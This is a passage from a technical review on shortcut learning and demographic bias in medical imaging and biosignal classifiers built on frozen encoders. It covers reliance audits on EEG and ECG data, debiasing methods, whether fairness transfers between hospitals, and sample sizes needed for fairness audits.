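The last step, Verify, applies two checks. The removal must reduce *G* more than removing the same number of random directions does, in every random trial. It must also keep ordinary accuracy within a preset margin, judged by the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. The verdict is "reliance, remedy certified" if the removal passes both checks and "reliance, remedy not certified" otherwise.

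### A planted shortcut in EEG recordings

An EEG measures voltages relative to a reference, such as one electrode or the average of all of them, and software can convert a recording from one reference to another. Mussabayeva and colleagues prepared three versions of every recording in NMT, a collection of normal and abnormal EEGs, each with a different reference. The patient's brain activity and diagnosis are the same in all three, so any change in the prediction must come from the reference.

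One study trained ten small encoders and then froze them. Half were trained only to recognise abnormal recordings, and half were also trained to reconstruct masked parts of the signal. For the exposed heads, the study created a link between reference and abnormality by giving one reference to 60% of the abnormal examples and about 7% of the normal ones. It repeated this with each reference in turn.

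With the second kind of encoder, the exposed head's AUROC fell from 0.836 with the planted link to 0.611 with the link reversed, while the control head's stayed at 0.774. *G* was 0.225 with this encoder and 0.197 with the first kind. Changing only the reference altered the exposed head's decision for 44.5% of the test recordings, compared with 13.8% for the control head. One normal recording received a 76% probability of being abnormal with one reference, but 14% and 19% with the other two.

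Three average embeddings can differ along at most two directions. Removing those two directions brought *G* to within about 0.001 of zero for both kinds of encoder, while removing random directions hardly changed it. The average AUROC for heads trained and tested on the same reference changed by no more than 0.001, so both remedies were certified. Ordinary tests, including training on one reference and testing on another, gave almost the same scores before and after the removal, so they would not have exposed the problem.

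This shows that the audit can detect a strong shortcut and confirm its removal when researchers already know whether the shortcut is present. The setting is unusually favourable because the researchers could observe each recording under every condition.

### Recording devices in ECG data

The ECG audits used a naturally occurring link between recording device and diagnosis. The public PTB-XL collection includes 8,888 ECGs from 7,237 patients, recorded at one site with two devices. With one device, 82% of the ECGs were normal, compared with 29% for the other, which gives an odds ratio between 11 and 12. The table shows AUROCs for two frozen encoders before and after removing one direction that encoded which device was used.

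| Encoder and head | Original link | Unrelated | Reversed | Original link, after removal | Unrelated, after removal | Reversed, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder, exposed | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.878 | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.913 |
| ECGFounder, control | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.911 | 0.913 |
| CLEF-Small, exposed | 0.903 | 0.845 | 0.790 | 0.805 | 0.828 | 0.847 |
| CLEF-Small, control | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.831 | 0.782 | 0.817 | 0.847 |

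Unlike in the EEG experiment, the control heads also did worse when the link was reversed. This is probably because the two devices were used on different kinds of patients, so a head that uses signs of age, for example, will score the two groups differently even if it learned nothing from the device. Subtracting the control head's fall keeps this effect out of *G*.

For ECGFounder, *G* was 0.023. The removal reduced it by 91%, to 0.002, more than removing any of 100 random directions did. With device and diagnosis unrelated, the control head's AUROC fell by 0.004, within the 0.01 allowed by the accuracy check, and the remedy was certified.

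Despite that certificate, removing the direction lowered the exposed head's AUROC from 0.943 to 0.911 when the original link was kept, so a hospital whose patients and devices stayed the same would get a less accurate classifier. Mussabayeva and colleagues describe this as losing the shortcut's advantage. But the control head, trained without the link, lost almost as much, so the removed direction apparently also carried information about the patients that the control head had used.

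CLEF-Small had a *G* of 0.060. Removing one direction lowered this to 0.022, again a larger reduction than removing any random direction produced, but AUROC fell by 0.039, almost four times the permitted loss. Both heads then performed better with the link reversed than with the original link. The researchers had tried to avoid removing disease information by subtracting the average embedding for each diagnosis before looking for the device direction, but this was evidently not enough, and the remedy was rejected.

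A third audit used ECGFounder with two devices at another site, where device and diagnosis were almost unrelated (odds ratio 1.04). Reweighting as strongly as before gave a *G* of 0.00007 and a verdict of "no reliance". Reweighting therefore does not by itself produce a high *G* when the head had no link to learn.

A device can also be a proxy for the year of the recording and the type of patient. A head that received only age, sex and recording year had a *G* of 0.061, as high as CLEF-Small's. The ECG result may therefore partly reflect reliance on signs of age or sex. The audit cannot separate these from the device, and it did not examine race. Among human-validated ECGs, ECGFounder's *G* was only 0.002, although one cell in that analysis contained just seven ECGs.

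### Why the less readable device mattered more

Among ECGs with the same diagnosis, a probe identified the device less accurately from CLEF-Small's embeddings than from ECGFounder's, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.96. Yet CLEF-Small's *G* was more than twice as high.

One likely reason is that CLEF-Small contains less information about the disease. It uses only one of the ECG's 12 leads, while ECGFounder uses all of them. When device and diagnosis were unrelated, CLEF-Small's control head had an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.914 for ECGFounder's. When evidence of disease is weak, a clue from the device can change the ranking of more patients.

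In the pneumonia example, a weaker disease signal can outweigh a less readable sex marker. Suppose the marker is wrong for 10% of patients, which lowers a probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.90, and the average disease scores of sick and healthy patients are half as far apart. The best exposed head then adds 1.26 instead of 1.61 to the logit of a patient marked as male, but *G* rises from 0.060 to 0.14 because the ranking depends on the marker more often.

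Mussabayeva and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two encoders differ in other ways. In their broader comparison, they also found that how easily the recording condition or site could be read from an encoder did not reliably predict its performance under new conditions. On one EEG task, the encoders from which the recording condition was easiest to read transferred worst, but on PTB-XL, the encoder from which the site was hardest to read did.

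### Varying the encoding instead of the link

An earlier test changes the encoder rather than the test population. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks with one head for the diagnosis and another for the patient's age. They multiplied the gradients from the age head to the encoder by a chosen number. Positive multipliers strengthened the encoder's representation of age, and negative ones weakened it. They trained 125 networks, five for each of 25 multipliers, and checked whether those that encoded age more strongly also had error rates that varied more with age.

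For pleural effusion on NIH X-rays, the rank correlation between the error of an age probe and the inequality of the error rates was −0.22, so more precise encoding of age went with more inequality. Dropping mainly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it strengthened the link between age and effusion, and the correlation became −0.67. With training data balanced by age, it was 0.12 and not significant.

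The same experiment shows especially clearly that how well a network encodes age does not determine how much its performance varies with age. Among networks whose age probes were wrong by 8.5 to 9.5 years on average, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% per decade after training on the biased data.

Brown and colleagues also tested race directly, with a classifier for enlarged hearts on CheXpert. Networks that encoded more strongly whether a patient was Black or White had more unequal error rates, with a correlation of 0.47. Acne is strongly linked to age, and an acne classifier was less sensitive in older patients, but changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on this inequality. The cause may be that acne looks different in older people or that the training set had too few older patients with acne.

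This test retrains the encoder, so a hospital cannot use it on an encoder that must stay frozen. The test also indicates whether a shortcut is present, but not how large its effect is. PhysioTRACE measures the shortcut's effect on AUROC without changing the encoder, but it does not compare error rates between groups.

### Related tests on sex, age and race

An older study by Makar and D'Amour is the closest demographic counterpart to PhysioTRACE's stress step. They created a link between sex and pneumonia in CheXpert, so that about 79% of women and 5% of men in the training data had pneumonia. They then tested the trained network on six populations, from one with a slightly stronger link to one with the link reversed. Its AUROC was highest when the link was as strong as in training, and fell quickly as the link weakened and reversed.

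The network therefore relied on sex, but the planted odds ratio was 81, far above the ratio in the ECG data. The researchers also fine-tuned the whole network, so the experiment did not test a frozen encoder. They kept the share of sick patients constant, but the share of women ranged from about a third to two thirds, so part of the change could come from the test being harder for one sex. *PhysioTRACE* holds both shares constant. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) also used deliberately biased sets of brain MRI scans and found that networks learned sex and race as shortcuts to a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease.

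The same patient cannot be X-rayed as a member of the other sex, so *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues, 2026) used a generative model to approximate this. The model produced 16 versions of each X-ray, covering both sexes and eight ages. The study trained classifiers for pleural effusion on CheXpert and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. An ordinary classifier's decision on a generated version differed from its decision on the original 14.3% of the time. This rose to 15.8% after training with a strong planted link between sex and diagnosis, and to 17.4% with a link between age and diagnosis.

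The 14.3% is hard to interpret because a decision can change either when the classifier relies on age or sex or when the generator accidentally alters signs of disease. The planted links raised the rate only slightly. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2026) compared generated X-rays with real ones from the target population. Simulating a different scanner always correctly predicted whether a classifier would do better or worse, and simulating a different sex did so in 83% of cases. The sex tests used classifiers trained on one sex and applied to the other, which changes the population but not the link between sex and disease.

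In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) used a method related to that of Brown and colleagues. They varied the mix of patients in the training data and added heads that either encouraged the network to encode sex or age or discouraged it from doing so. Both kinds of head narrowed the gap between the sexes when the training data were balanced or mostly from women, but had little effect when the data were mostly from men. Results were best for younger patients with every mix, so uneven numbers in the training data cannot fully explain the age gap.

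The software in *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as information about an attribute that remains in the embedding once the diagnosis is known, so a sex marker counts as a shortcut even if the head ignores it. Three of the 13 detection methods the paper evaluated reported a shortcut every time in artificial data that contained none.

### What a test on demographic groups would need

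Reweighting cannot fill an empty cell, and when a cell is nearly empty, the result depends on a handful of patients. If only ten women in the pneumonia example were ill, each would have to count 25 times to reach the reversed version's total of 250. Mussabayeva and colleagues required at least 75 ECGs in every cell of each test set. For a group that makes up 5% of patients and a finding present in 10% of that group, 75 sick patients would require a test set of 15,000. Combining race with sex or age raises the number further. The same problem arises in training the control head, and Makar and D'Amour warn that highly variable weights make training unstable.

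The method also assumes that the images within each cell would look the same in the new population. This assumption fails at a hospital where women come for treatment later, with more advanced pneumonia, even if the odds ratio is identical.

Deciding whether the link is a shortcut or real epidemiology is harder. As the theory section showed, a head that uses the link predicts better than one that ignores it if the link also holds in the clinic, and worse if the link exists only in the training data. In the pneumonia example, the exposed head has a *G* of 0.060 in both cases. The training data also look the same in both cases, so the tester needs base rates from other hospitals or population studies.

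For many conditions, the link between group and diagnosis will be partly real and partly an effect of how the hospital collected its data. PhysioTRACE's ECG audits also included weaker forms of the original and reversed links. Designers of a demographic test could similarly choose weightings from the range of odds ratios observed at real hospitals. For heart failure, which is much more common in old age, that range would not include a full reversal of the link with age.

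## Attempts to correct the bias, and whether they hold at another hospital

A developer who finds that a classifier performs worse for some groups can try to correct the head, the embedding or the encoder. The options depend on which of these the developer can change and whether they know each patient's group.

| Correction | What must be open to change | Group needed for fitting | Group needed for each new patient |
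|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced or worst-group training | The head | Yes | No |
| Group-specific thresholds | The threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Debiased embedding | A layer between encoder and head | Yes | No |
| Fair retraining | The encoder's weights | Yes | No |

### Balancing the head's training data

The simplest correction is to give some training patients more weight than others, but "balancing the groups" can mean two things. In the pneumonia example from the previous section, half of the 400 men and a sixth of the 600 women were ill. Giving men and women equal total weight leaves the odds ratio at 5, so sex still helps predict the diagnosis. Giving equal weight to all four combinations of sex and diagnosis brings the odds ratio to 1, so sex no longer helps predict it.

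This may explain some results in *Improving Fairness of Automated Chest X-ray Diagnosis by Contrastive Learning* (2024), which equalised only the sizes of the groups when training a DenseNet-121. That did not reduce disparities by sex or age in the MIDRC X-ray collection, or by sex in the NIH collection.

Worst-group training adjusts the weights as it goes. The best-known version, Group DRO, looks for the classifier that minimises

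max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*),

so whichever group currently has the highest loss gets the most weight. Developers can apply it to a head alone, but most published tests train the whole network.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether a network that relies on a shortcut has also learned the features it should use. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where 95% of the birds appeared against the matching background. Accuracy was 73.8% for the worst combination of bird and background, but the same network's worst accuracy was 93.7% when the birds were shown on plain grey. The embedding therefore captured the birds' features well, but the head gave the background too much weight.

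Their remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting, replaces the head with one trained on a small dataset in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. The table compares it with ordinary training and Group DRO on the bird pictures and on CelebA portraits. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the training images show blond men.

| Method | Birds, worst group | Birds, average | Portraits, worst group | Portraits, average |
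|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| New head on balanced data | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

Training a new head worked about as well as Group DRO, which retrains the whole network and needs group labels for all the training data. The average fell because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

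These encoders are a favourable case because they had already learned the task from labelled images, whereas a medical foundation model may never have learned the signs of the disease in question.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. In their training data, nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, but none of the malignant ones did. The researchers therefore pasted patches into some malignant images, then retrained the head of a fully trained network on 60 images of each kind.

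| Lesion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |

The lowest group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 90.1% to 87.4%. But much of the gain could come from a lower threshold for classifying lesions as malignant. Among lesions without a patch, sensitivity rose by 21 points and the false-positive rate by 17, so Youden's J increased only from 0.59 to 0.64. Only 12% of the original training images were malignant, compared with half of the retraining images, and that alone would make the new head classify more lesions as malignant. The large improvement for images with patches is also hard to interpret, because the head could have learned to detect the pasting.

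The new head gave zero weight to 96% of the features. Some of the features it kept responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images with one. A linear head cannot use such a feature for the lesion alone, and at best can offset the patch's effect with other features, if the embedding has suitable ones.

### New heads for chest X-rays

Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, tested whether a new head could reduce demographic disparities. They froze a DenseNet-121 trained to recognise diseases in CheXpert and replaced its last layer with XGBoost, a decision-tree method. They chose its settings by a score that rewards overall performance and penalises gaps by sex, age and race. The new head reduced these gaps about as much as, or more than, retraining the whole network with reweighting or adversarial training. The largest reductions came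 from combining it with active learning, which repeatedly adds the images the classifier is least sure about. These reductions held on CheXpert and on MIMIC-CXR, which neither the encoder nor the head had used in training.

The main measure in this study, the area under the precision–recall curve, depends on the base rate. A classifier that guesses at random scores the base rate, so two groups can get different scores even if the classifier ranks their patients equally well. In CheXpert, 18.3% of the images of Black patients show an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% of those of White patients. Part of the racial gap may therefore come from this difference in base rates rather than from the head.

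The researchers also published missed-case rates for pleural effusion in women. The rate fell from 15.9% to 14.9% for White women and from 15.4% to 14.3% for Black women, but rose from 13.6% to 13.9% for Asian women. The gap between the highest and lowest of these rates shrank from 2.3 points to 1.0. Both gaps are small, and Black patients make up only about 7% of the collection.

The results were weaker with foundation models. In an earlier student report, *Lightweight Model Adaptation for Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning Models*, Mottez put new heads on frozen RAD-DINO and MedImageInsight. With MedImageInsight, the age gap shrank on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The race and sex gaps grew on CheXpert, while on MIMIC-CXR the sex gap shrank and the race gap stayed the same. RAD-DINO comes without a disease classifier, so Mottez had no original head to compare with. Mottez found no statistically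 significant pattern, so the success with the DenseNet may not carry over to the encoders that clinical teams now use.

All these methods need a dataset with known groups. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) points out that developers may have neither group labels nor permission to retrain a deployed system. Its method needs neither, but it raised worst-group accuracy only from 45.9% to 63.8% on the bird pictures and from 43.4% to 53.8% on the portraits.

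### Group-specific thresholds

A clinic that can see only the classifier's scores can set a different threshold for each group. In the first example of the theory section, thresholds of 61% and 37% gave both groups the same error rates without changing the head. But if the embedding carries less disease information for one group, adjusting thresholds can only trade missed cases for false alarms.

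Age is the least controversial attribute to use. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* took a commercial tool developed for adults and set new thresholds for children, which improved its performance, especially in younger children. The children were mostly European and each abnormality was present in only a few of them, so the thresholds need testing elsewhere.

Race is much more contentious. Under race-specific thresholds, two patients with identical X-rays and scores can receive different decisions because their recorded race differs. Race is also a social category that serves as a loose proxy for things such as income, access to care and ancestry, and those relationships vary from place to place. American medicine has recently abandoned a race adjustment in a common formula for kidney function. The adjustment gave Black patients higher estimates than other patients with the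 same blood test result, which could delay their referral for a transplant. In 2021, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula without race.

Race-specific thresholds also carry a legal risk. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule requiring federally funded health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule did not ban every use of race, but a race-specific threshold could well draw scrutiny.

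However, a single threshold can also treat groups unequally. In the same theoretical example, a shared threshold of 50% detected 79% of cases in one group and 62% in the other. A hospital that rejects race-specific thresholds still has to decide whether to accept such a difference or reduce it some other way.

### Debiasing CT embeddings

Correcting the embedding makes it unnecessary to know a new patient's group. Linear methods such as LEACE and ComBat correct it with a fixed formula, while adversarial methods learn the transformation.

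In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) used embeddings from Google's CT encoder, from which they had earlier predicted patients' sex almost perfectly. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each embedding from 1,408 numbers to 500 and then reconstructs the original. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict sex and age from the compressed version. The autoencoder is trained to keep the reconstruction accurate while making the adversary's predictions fail. The method requires only the embeddings and the patients' attributes, so a hospital could use it with an encoder it accesses through an interface, and reuse the output for several heads.

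On lung scans from 2,199 test patients, the AUROC of a linear probe for sex fell from 0.999 to 0.669. The average error in predicting age rose from 2.7 years to 4.2, which may mean that nearly all linear information about age was removed, because everyone in the trial was between 55 and 74. If ages were evenly spread, guessing the midpoint for every patient would give an average error of only about five years.

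Heads trained to predict lung cancer within one or two years had smaller sensitivity gaps by sex and age after the debiasing. Their accuracy stayed at about 98.6% for one year and 97.7% for two, and their AUROC rose slightly. AUROC is more informative here because accuracy is a poor measure for a rare disease. If 1.4% of patients develop cancer, a head that flags nobody is right 98.6% of the time. That head also has no sensitivity gap, because its sensitivity is zero in every group, so the smaller gaps would be more convincing alongside each group's sensitivity.

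The researchers then flipped the cancer labels of a growing share of the men in the training data. The sensitivity gap between the sexes approached 100 points with the original embeddings but never exceeded 4.6 with the debiased ones. This makes sense, because a head that cannot distinguish men from women cannot learn a separate rule for men. The small gap does not show that the debiased head still predicted cancer accurately, since wrong labels for men could have harmed its predictions for both sexes equally.

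Zheng and colleagues did not test race, other hospitals or nonlinear probes. Nonlinear probes matter because an MLP could still recover sex from chest X-ray embeddings after linear erasure. Adversarial training can also remove nonlinear information, but only the information that the adversary can detect.

### Retraining the encoder for fairness

Developers with access to an encoder's weights can remove demographic information while training it. *FairEnc* (Elhabebe, El-Baz and Liu, 2026) did this for glaucoma, starting from CLIP. Clinical notes often mention a patient's age, sex or race, so training CLIP to match an eye image with its note can lead the encoder to learn those attributes.

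The researchers used a language model to rewrite each note, once without demographic details and five times with random ones, and trained the text encoder to give the versions similar embeddings. For the image encoder, they added a penalty on the statistical dependence between the features and race, sex, ethnicity and language, along with adversaries trained to predict these attributes. They trained the system on Harvard-FairVLMed, a dataset of 10,000 eye images with notes, then fitted linear heads to the image features.

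They also tested the encoder on 1,158 photographs from 656 patients in Egypt, taken with a different type of camera. They trained new heads on the local images, so this tests whether the encoder's fairness transfers, but not whether a finished classifier's does.

| Test patients | AUROC, CLIP | AUROC, FairEnc |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard, all | 0.737 | 0.756 |
| Harvard, Black | 0.733 | 0.750 |
| Harvard, Hispanic | 0.644 | 0.678 |
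| Harvard, women | 0.713 | 0.731 |
| Egypt, all | 0.751 | 0.717 |
| Egypt, women | 0.760 | 0.718 |
| Egypt, men | 0.729 | 0.700 |
| Egypt, under 30 | 0.810 | 0.735 |
| Egypt, 30 to 60 | 0.710 | 0.666 |
| Egypt, over 60 | 0.718 | 0.689 |

On the Harvard data, fair training helped the worst-served groups and raised the overall AUROC. The gap in error rates between racial groups fell from 14.0 to 6.7 points, although the gap between the sexes rose from 6.3 to 7.4.

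In Egypt, the error-rate gaps shrank from 3.3 to 2.5 points by sex and from 9.7 to 6.5 by age, even though the fair training did not include age. But AUROC fell in every group. Results varied considerably across the three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.035 for FairEnc's overall AUROC, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

Corrections can also act on the images themselves. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that randomly altering the training images made demographics harder to detect and improved fairness. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) applied fairness corrections only to the software that reconstructs images before they reach a classifier. The best correction reduced sex disparities by a median of 16.5%, but results varied by disease and attribute.

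### From one hospital to another

The largest test of whether corrections transfer is *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a separate study from the 2025 audit of CheXzero. It covers X-rays, skin photographs and eye images. All its disease classifiers were DenseNet-121 networks trained end to end, starting from weights learned on everyday photographs. The researchers froze the networks only after training, to examine what their features encoded.

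They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect three diseases or the absence of any finding. Besides ordinary training, they used five corrections: resampling to equalise the groups, Group DRO, two adversarial methods (DANN and CDANN) and averaging the weights during training. They measured disparity as the difference in underdiagnosis between two groups, such as Black and White patients or people aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

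Ordinary training produced age gaps of up to 30 points. The corrections worked well on other patients from the training dataset, MIMIC-CXR. For an enlarged heart, Group DRO and DANN could close a 20-point age gap with little change in AUROC. But for "no finding", networks with more equal error rates had less equal calibration (correlations between −0.45 and −0.85, depending on the attribute) and lower F1 scores.

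*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, a 2023 preprint by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, gives more detailed results for the other specialties. For skin lesions, the gaps were below 2 points, so there was little to correct. For retinopathy, a disease of the retina, underdiagnosis rates differed by 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by only 3 between men and women. Corrections narrowed these gaps too, with little loss of AUROC, but only the X-ray networks were tested on data from other hospitals.

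For that test, Yang and colleagues used five more X-ray collections: CheXpert, two from Maryland, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Networks with a high AUROC at the training hospital tended to have one elsewhere too, but fairness transferred much less reliably. Across 16 combinations of task and attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap at the training hospital and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and weakly positive in three. It ranged from 0.98 for pleural effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race. In that last case, choosing the network that was fairest at the training hospital would tend to give a less fair one at the new hospital.

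A simple identity shows how this can happen:

gap at new hospital = gap at home + change in group 1 − change in group 2.

Equalising error rates between groups at one hospital does not equalise how much those rates change at another. One network trained on CheXpert wrongly labelled women and men as healthy at almost the same rate on CheXpert data, with a difference of −0.1 points. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points (figures are rounded).

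The researchers then asked how a developer with data from only one hospital should choose a network. They considered only networks whose AUROC was close to that of the best ordinary network, and tested eight selection rules on 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the network from which a probe could predict the attribute least accurately led to smaller gaps on the external datasets than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, DANN, which removes demographic information from the features, transferred best.

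This evidence is useful but less certain than the published *p*-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ suggests. No rank test on 42 pairs of results could produce a value that small. The test apparently treated 1,000 resampled averages as independent observations. CheXpert was the only external collection that recorded race, so the conclusion about racial gaps rests on data from one new hospital.

### Why encoding predicted disparity here but not in RAD-DINO

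Even at the hospital where they were trained, networks that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 for the published examples. In 2026, Gupta and colleagues found no such relationship for heads trained on frozen RAD-DINO features, where the layers that encoded race most weakly gave some of the largest gaps.

The most important difference is probably how the encoding arises. If a network trains end to end and sex helps predict the label, training strengthens both the sex signal in the features and the head's reliance on it, so a probe can roughly indicate reliance. RAD-DINO's features were fixed before any head was trained, so they encode sex and race whether or not a particular head uses that information.

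The two studies also used different measures, with Yang and colleagues comparing missed cases at a threshold and Gupta and colleagues comparing AUROCs. If a head shifts all of one group's scores up or down equally, the number of missed cases in that group changes but the AUROC within the group doesn't. A head on RAD-DINO could therefore rely on race in a way that affects missed cases but not within-group AUROCs.

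The test site explains less of the difference in findings, because the networks trained end to end also showed the relationship on MIMIC-CXR, the only collection Gupta and colleagues used. The number of systems tested may matter more, since a correlation that appears across many networks can easily go undetected in a handful of combinations of heads and layers.

The advice to choose the model with the least demographic encoding remains untested for frozen encoders. A direct test would train heads on many frozen encoders, or on one encoder debiased to different degrees, and compare missed cases at several hospitals. FairEnc's smaller gaps in Egypt fit the advice, but they came with lower AUROCs for every group.

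### Levelling down

The Egyptian results are an example of levelling down. Compared with ordinary CLIP, the AUROC gap between the sexes shrank from 0.031 to 0.019 because women's AUROC, which had been higher, fell more than men's. According to *SWiFT* (2025), fairness constraints during training often reduce accuracy for both groups because they do not explicitly protect the underrepresented one.

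Yang and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They selected only models with a good overall AUROC at the training hospital, but they judged success at other hospitals by the size of the gap. A smaller gap could mean fewer missed cases in the worse-served group or more missed cases in the better-served group, so the advantage of weak encoding does not by itself show that any patient benefits.

One reply is that developers should maximise performance in the worst-served group instead of minimising the gap. They would then never prefer a classifier merely because it harms the better-served group. In Egypt, they would choose CLIP over FairEnc, because its lowest group AUROC was higher by both sex (0.729 against 0.700) and age (0.710 against 0.666). On the Harvard data, they would choose FairEnc for all four attributes, though the difference by language was negligible.

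The worst-served group is often small, so under this rule its measured performance may be low by chance, and a developer who compares many classifiers may pick one that was just lucky in that group. The rule can also make results much worse for other groups in order to make them slightly better for the worst-served one. In the second example of the theory section, sick patients had an average score of 2 in group A and 1 in group B, because the embedding contained less disease information for group B. Suppose half of each group is ill and the head is not given the patient's group. The best cut-off is a score of 1 for group A and 0.5 for group B.

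| Cut-off for everyone | Error rate, A | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9% | 32.9% |
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 30.9% |

Group B has the higher loss under any rule that treats higher scores as stronger evidence of disease, so worst-group training applies group B's best rule to everyone. Compared with using group A's best rule, this prevents 20 errors per 1,000 patients in group B but adds 29 in group A, where the false-positive rate rises from 16% to 31%. Separate heads would give each group its own best rule, but the clinic would have to know every patient's group, which raises the same objections as race-specific thresholds.

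## How to audit a system built in layers

When a classifier misses more disease in one group than in another, the cause may lie in the encoder, the head, the labels, the threshold or the patients. The evidence in the previous sections suggests an order for checking these, although no regulator or professional body has adopted it as a standard.

1. Record the encoder's version and its pretraining data.
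2. Measure disparities for each task at the threshold the clinic uses, with confidence intervals.
3. Rank patient attributes by how strongly they go with the diagnosis locally.
4. Test whether the head relies on the highest-ranked attributes, and on sex, age and race in any case.
5. Change one layer at a time to find the source of the disparity.

An audit should measure performance gaps between groups before testing reliance on attributes such as race, because one measurement can't replace the other. Among the encoders Kim and colleagues compared, DINOv2-base tied for the highest reliance on race but had the smallest AUROC gap between racial groups, at 0.056. XRV-DenseNet had the lowest reliance and one of the largest gaps, at 0.083.

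### Recording and measuring

To identify the system, the auditor needs the encoder's name and version, the part of its output that the head receives, and the way the software prepares the images. Gupta and colleagues, for example, got different disparities from RAD-DINO just by changing which of its layers fed the head.

The pretraining data matter in an audit because they may include the test patients. Kim and colleagues excluded MedCLIP and PubMedCLIP from their study of MIMIC-CXR because the developers of both had used reports from that collection. An encoder may perform unusually well on patients in its pretraining data, so an audit on those patients could miss problems that would appear with new ones.

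For each task, the auditor then compares missed cases, false alarms and AUROC between groups. Unequal error rates with similar AUROCs suggest that the cause is base rates, reliance or the threshold. A lower AUROC in one group suggests a problem with that group's images, labels or embeddings. The test patients should come from the hospital that will use the classifier, because disparities at one hospital often don't predict those at another.

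Glocker and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals from 2,000 resampled test sets. They also reran their feature analysis with one X-ray per patient, to rule out an effect of repeated images, and reached the same conclusions.

### Sample size for a gap in missed cases

Suppose an audit should be able to detect a sensitivity of 80% in one group against 75% in another. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each group needs

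*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients with the disease, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two sensitivities. The first factor is 7.84 and the rest is 0.3475/0.0025 = 139, so *n* is about 1,090. If 5% of patients have the disease, the audit needs about 21,800 patients per group. The table gives rounded numbers for other gaps.

| Sensitivities | Sick patients per group | All patients per group, 5% ill | All patients per group, 20% ill |
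|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 78% | 6,500 | 130,000 | 32,500 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 21,800 | 5,450 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 5,800 | 1,450 |
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 1,600 | 400 |

A hospital can avoid much of this work by searching its records for patients with the disease, because healthy patients do not affect sensitivity. The search must not depend on the classifier's output, or it will leave out the cases the classifier missed.

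Auditing a small group still requires a very large sample. If the group with 75% sensitivity makes up 5% of all patients, the audit needs about 615 sick patients from it. At 5% prevalence, finding them takes 12,300 patients from this group and 246,000 overall, almost six times the size of the whole CheXpert sample that Glocker and colleagues used. Testing ten findings instead of one, with a correspondingly stricter significance level, raises the 1,090 in the table to about 1,850.

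Several images from one patient provide less information than the same number of images from different patients. The CheXpert sample has about three X-rays per patient. If errors on the same patient's images have a correlation of 0.5, then 3,000 images from 1,000 patients provide only as much information as 1,500 independent images. Mussabayeva and colleagues found an extreme case in an EEG dataset, where 15,312 test recordings came from four people. Treating the recordings as independent would have made the confidence intervals 14 to 31 times too narrow.

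An audit that is too small may still be useful if the auditors report which disparities they could not rule out. With 200 sick patients in each of two groups and a measured sensitivity of 80% in both, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +8 percentage points, so it would be misleading to summarize the result as "no significant disparity".

### Choosing attributes and testing reliance

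Kim and colleagues recommend using local odds ratios to decide which attributes to examine first, because these ratios predicted reliance far better than a probe did. They add 0.5 to each of the four counts in the ratio so that a count of zero does not make the ratio zero or infinite.

Patients who are imaged often tend to be sicker and can distort the result. Odds ratios based on all images and on one image per patient had a rank correlation of 0.76, so calculating both is worthwhile. Kim and colleagues offer this advice to hospitals that, like theirs, have many inpatients. Testing it elsewhere would require linked medical records, which no public chest X-ray collection has yet.

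Sex, age and race belong on the list whatever their rank. As an earlier example showed, a head's use of race can noticeably change how many cases it misses in one group while barely changing its AUROC.

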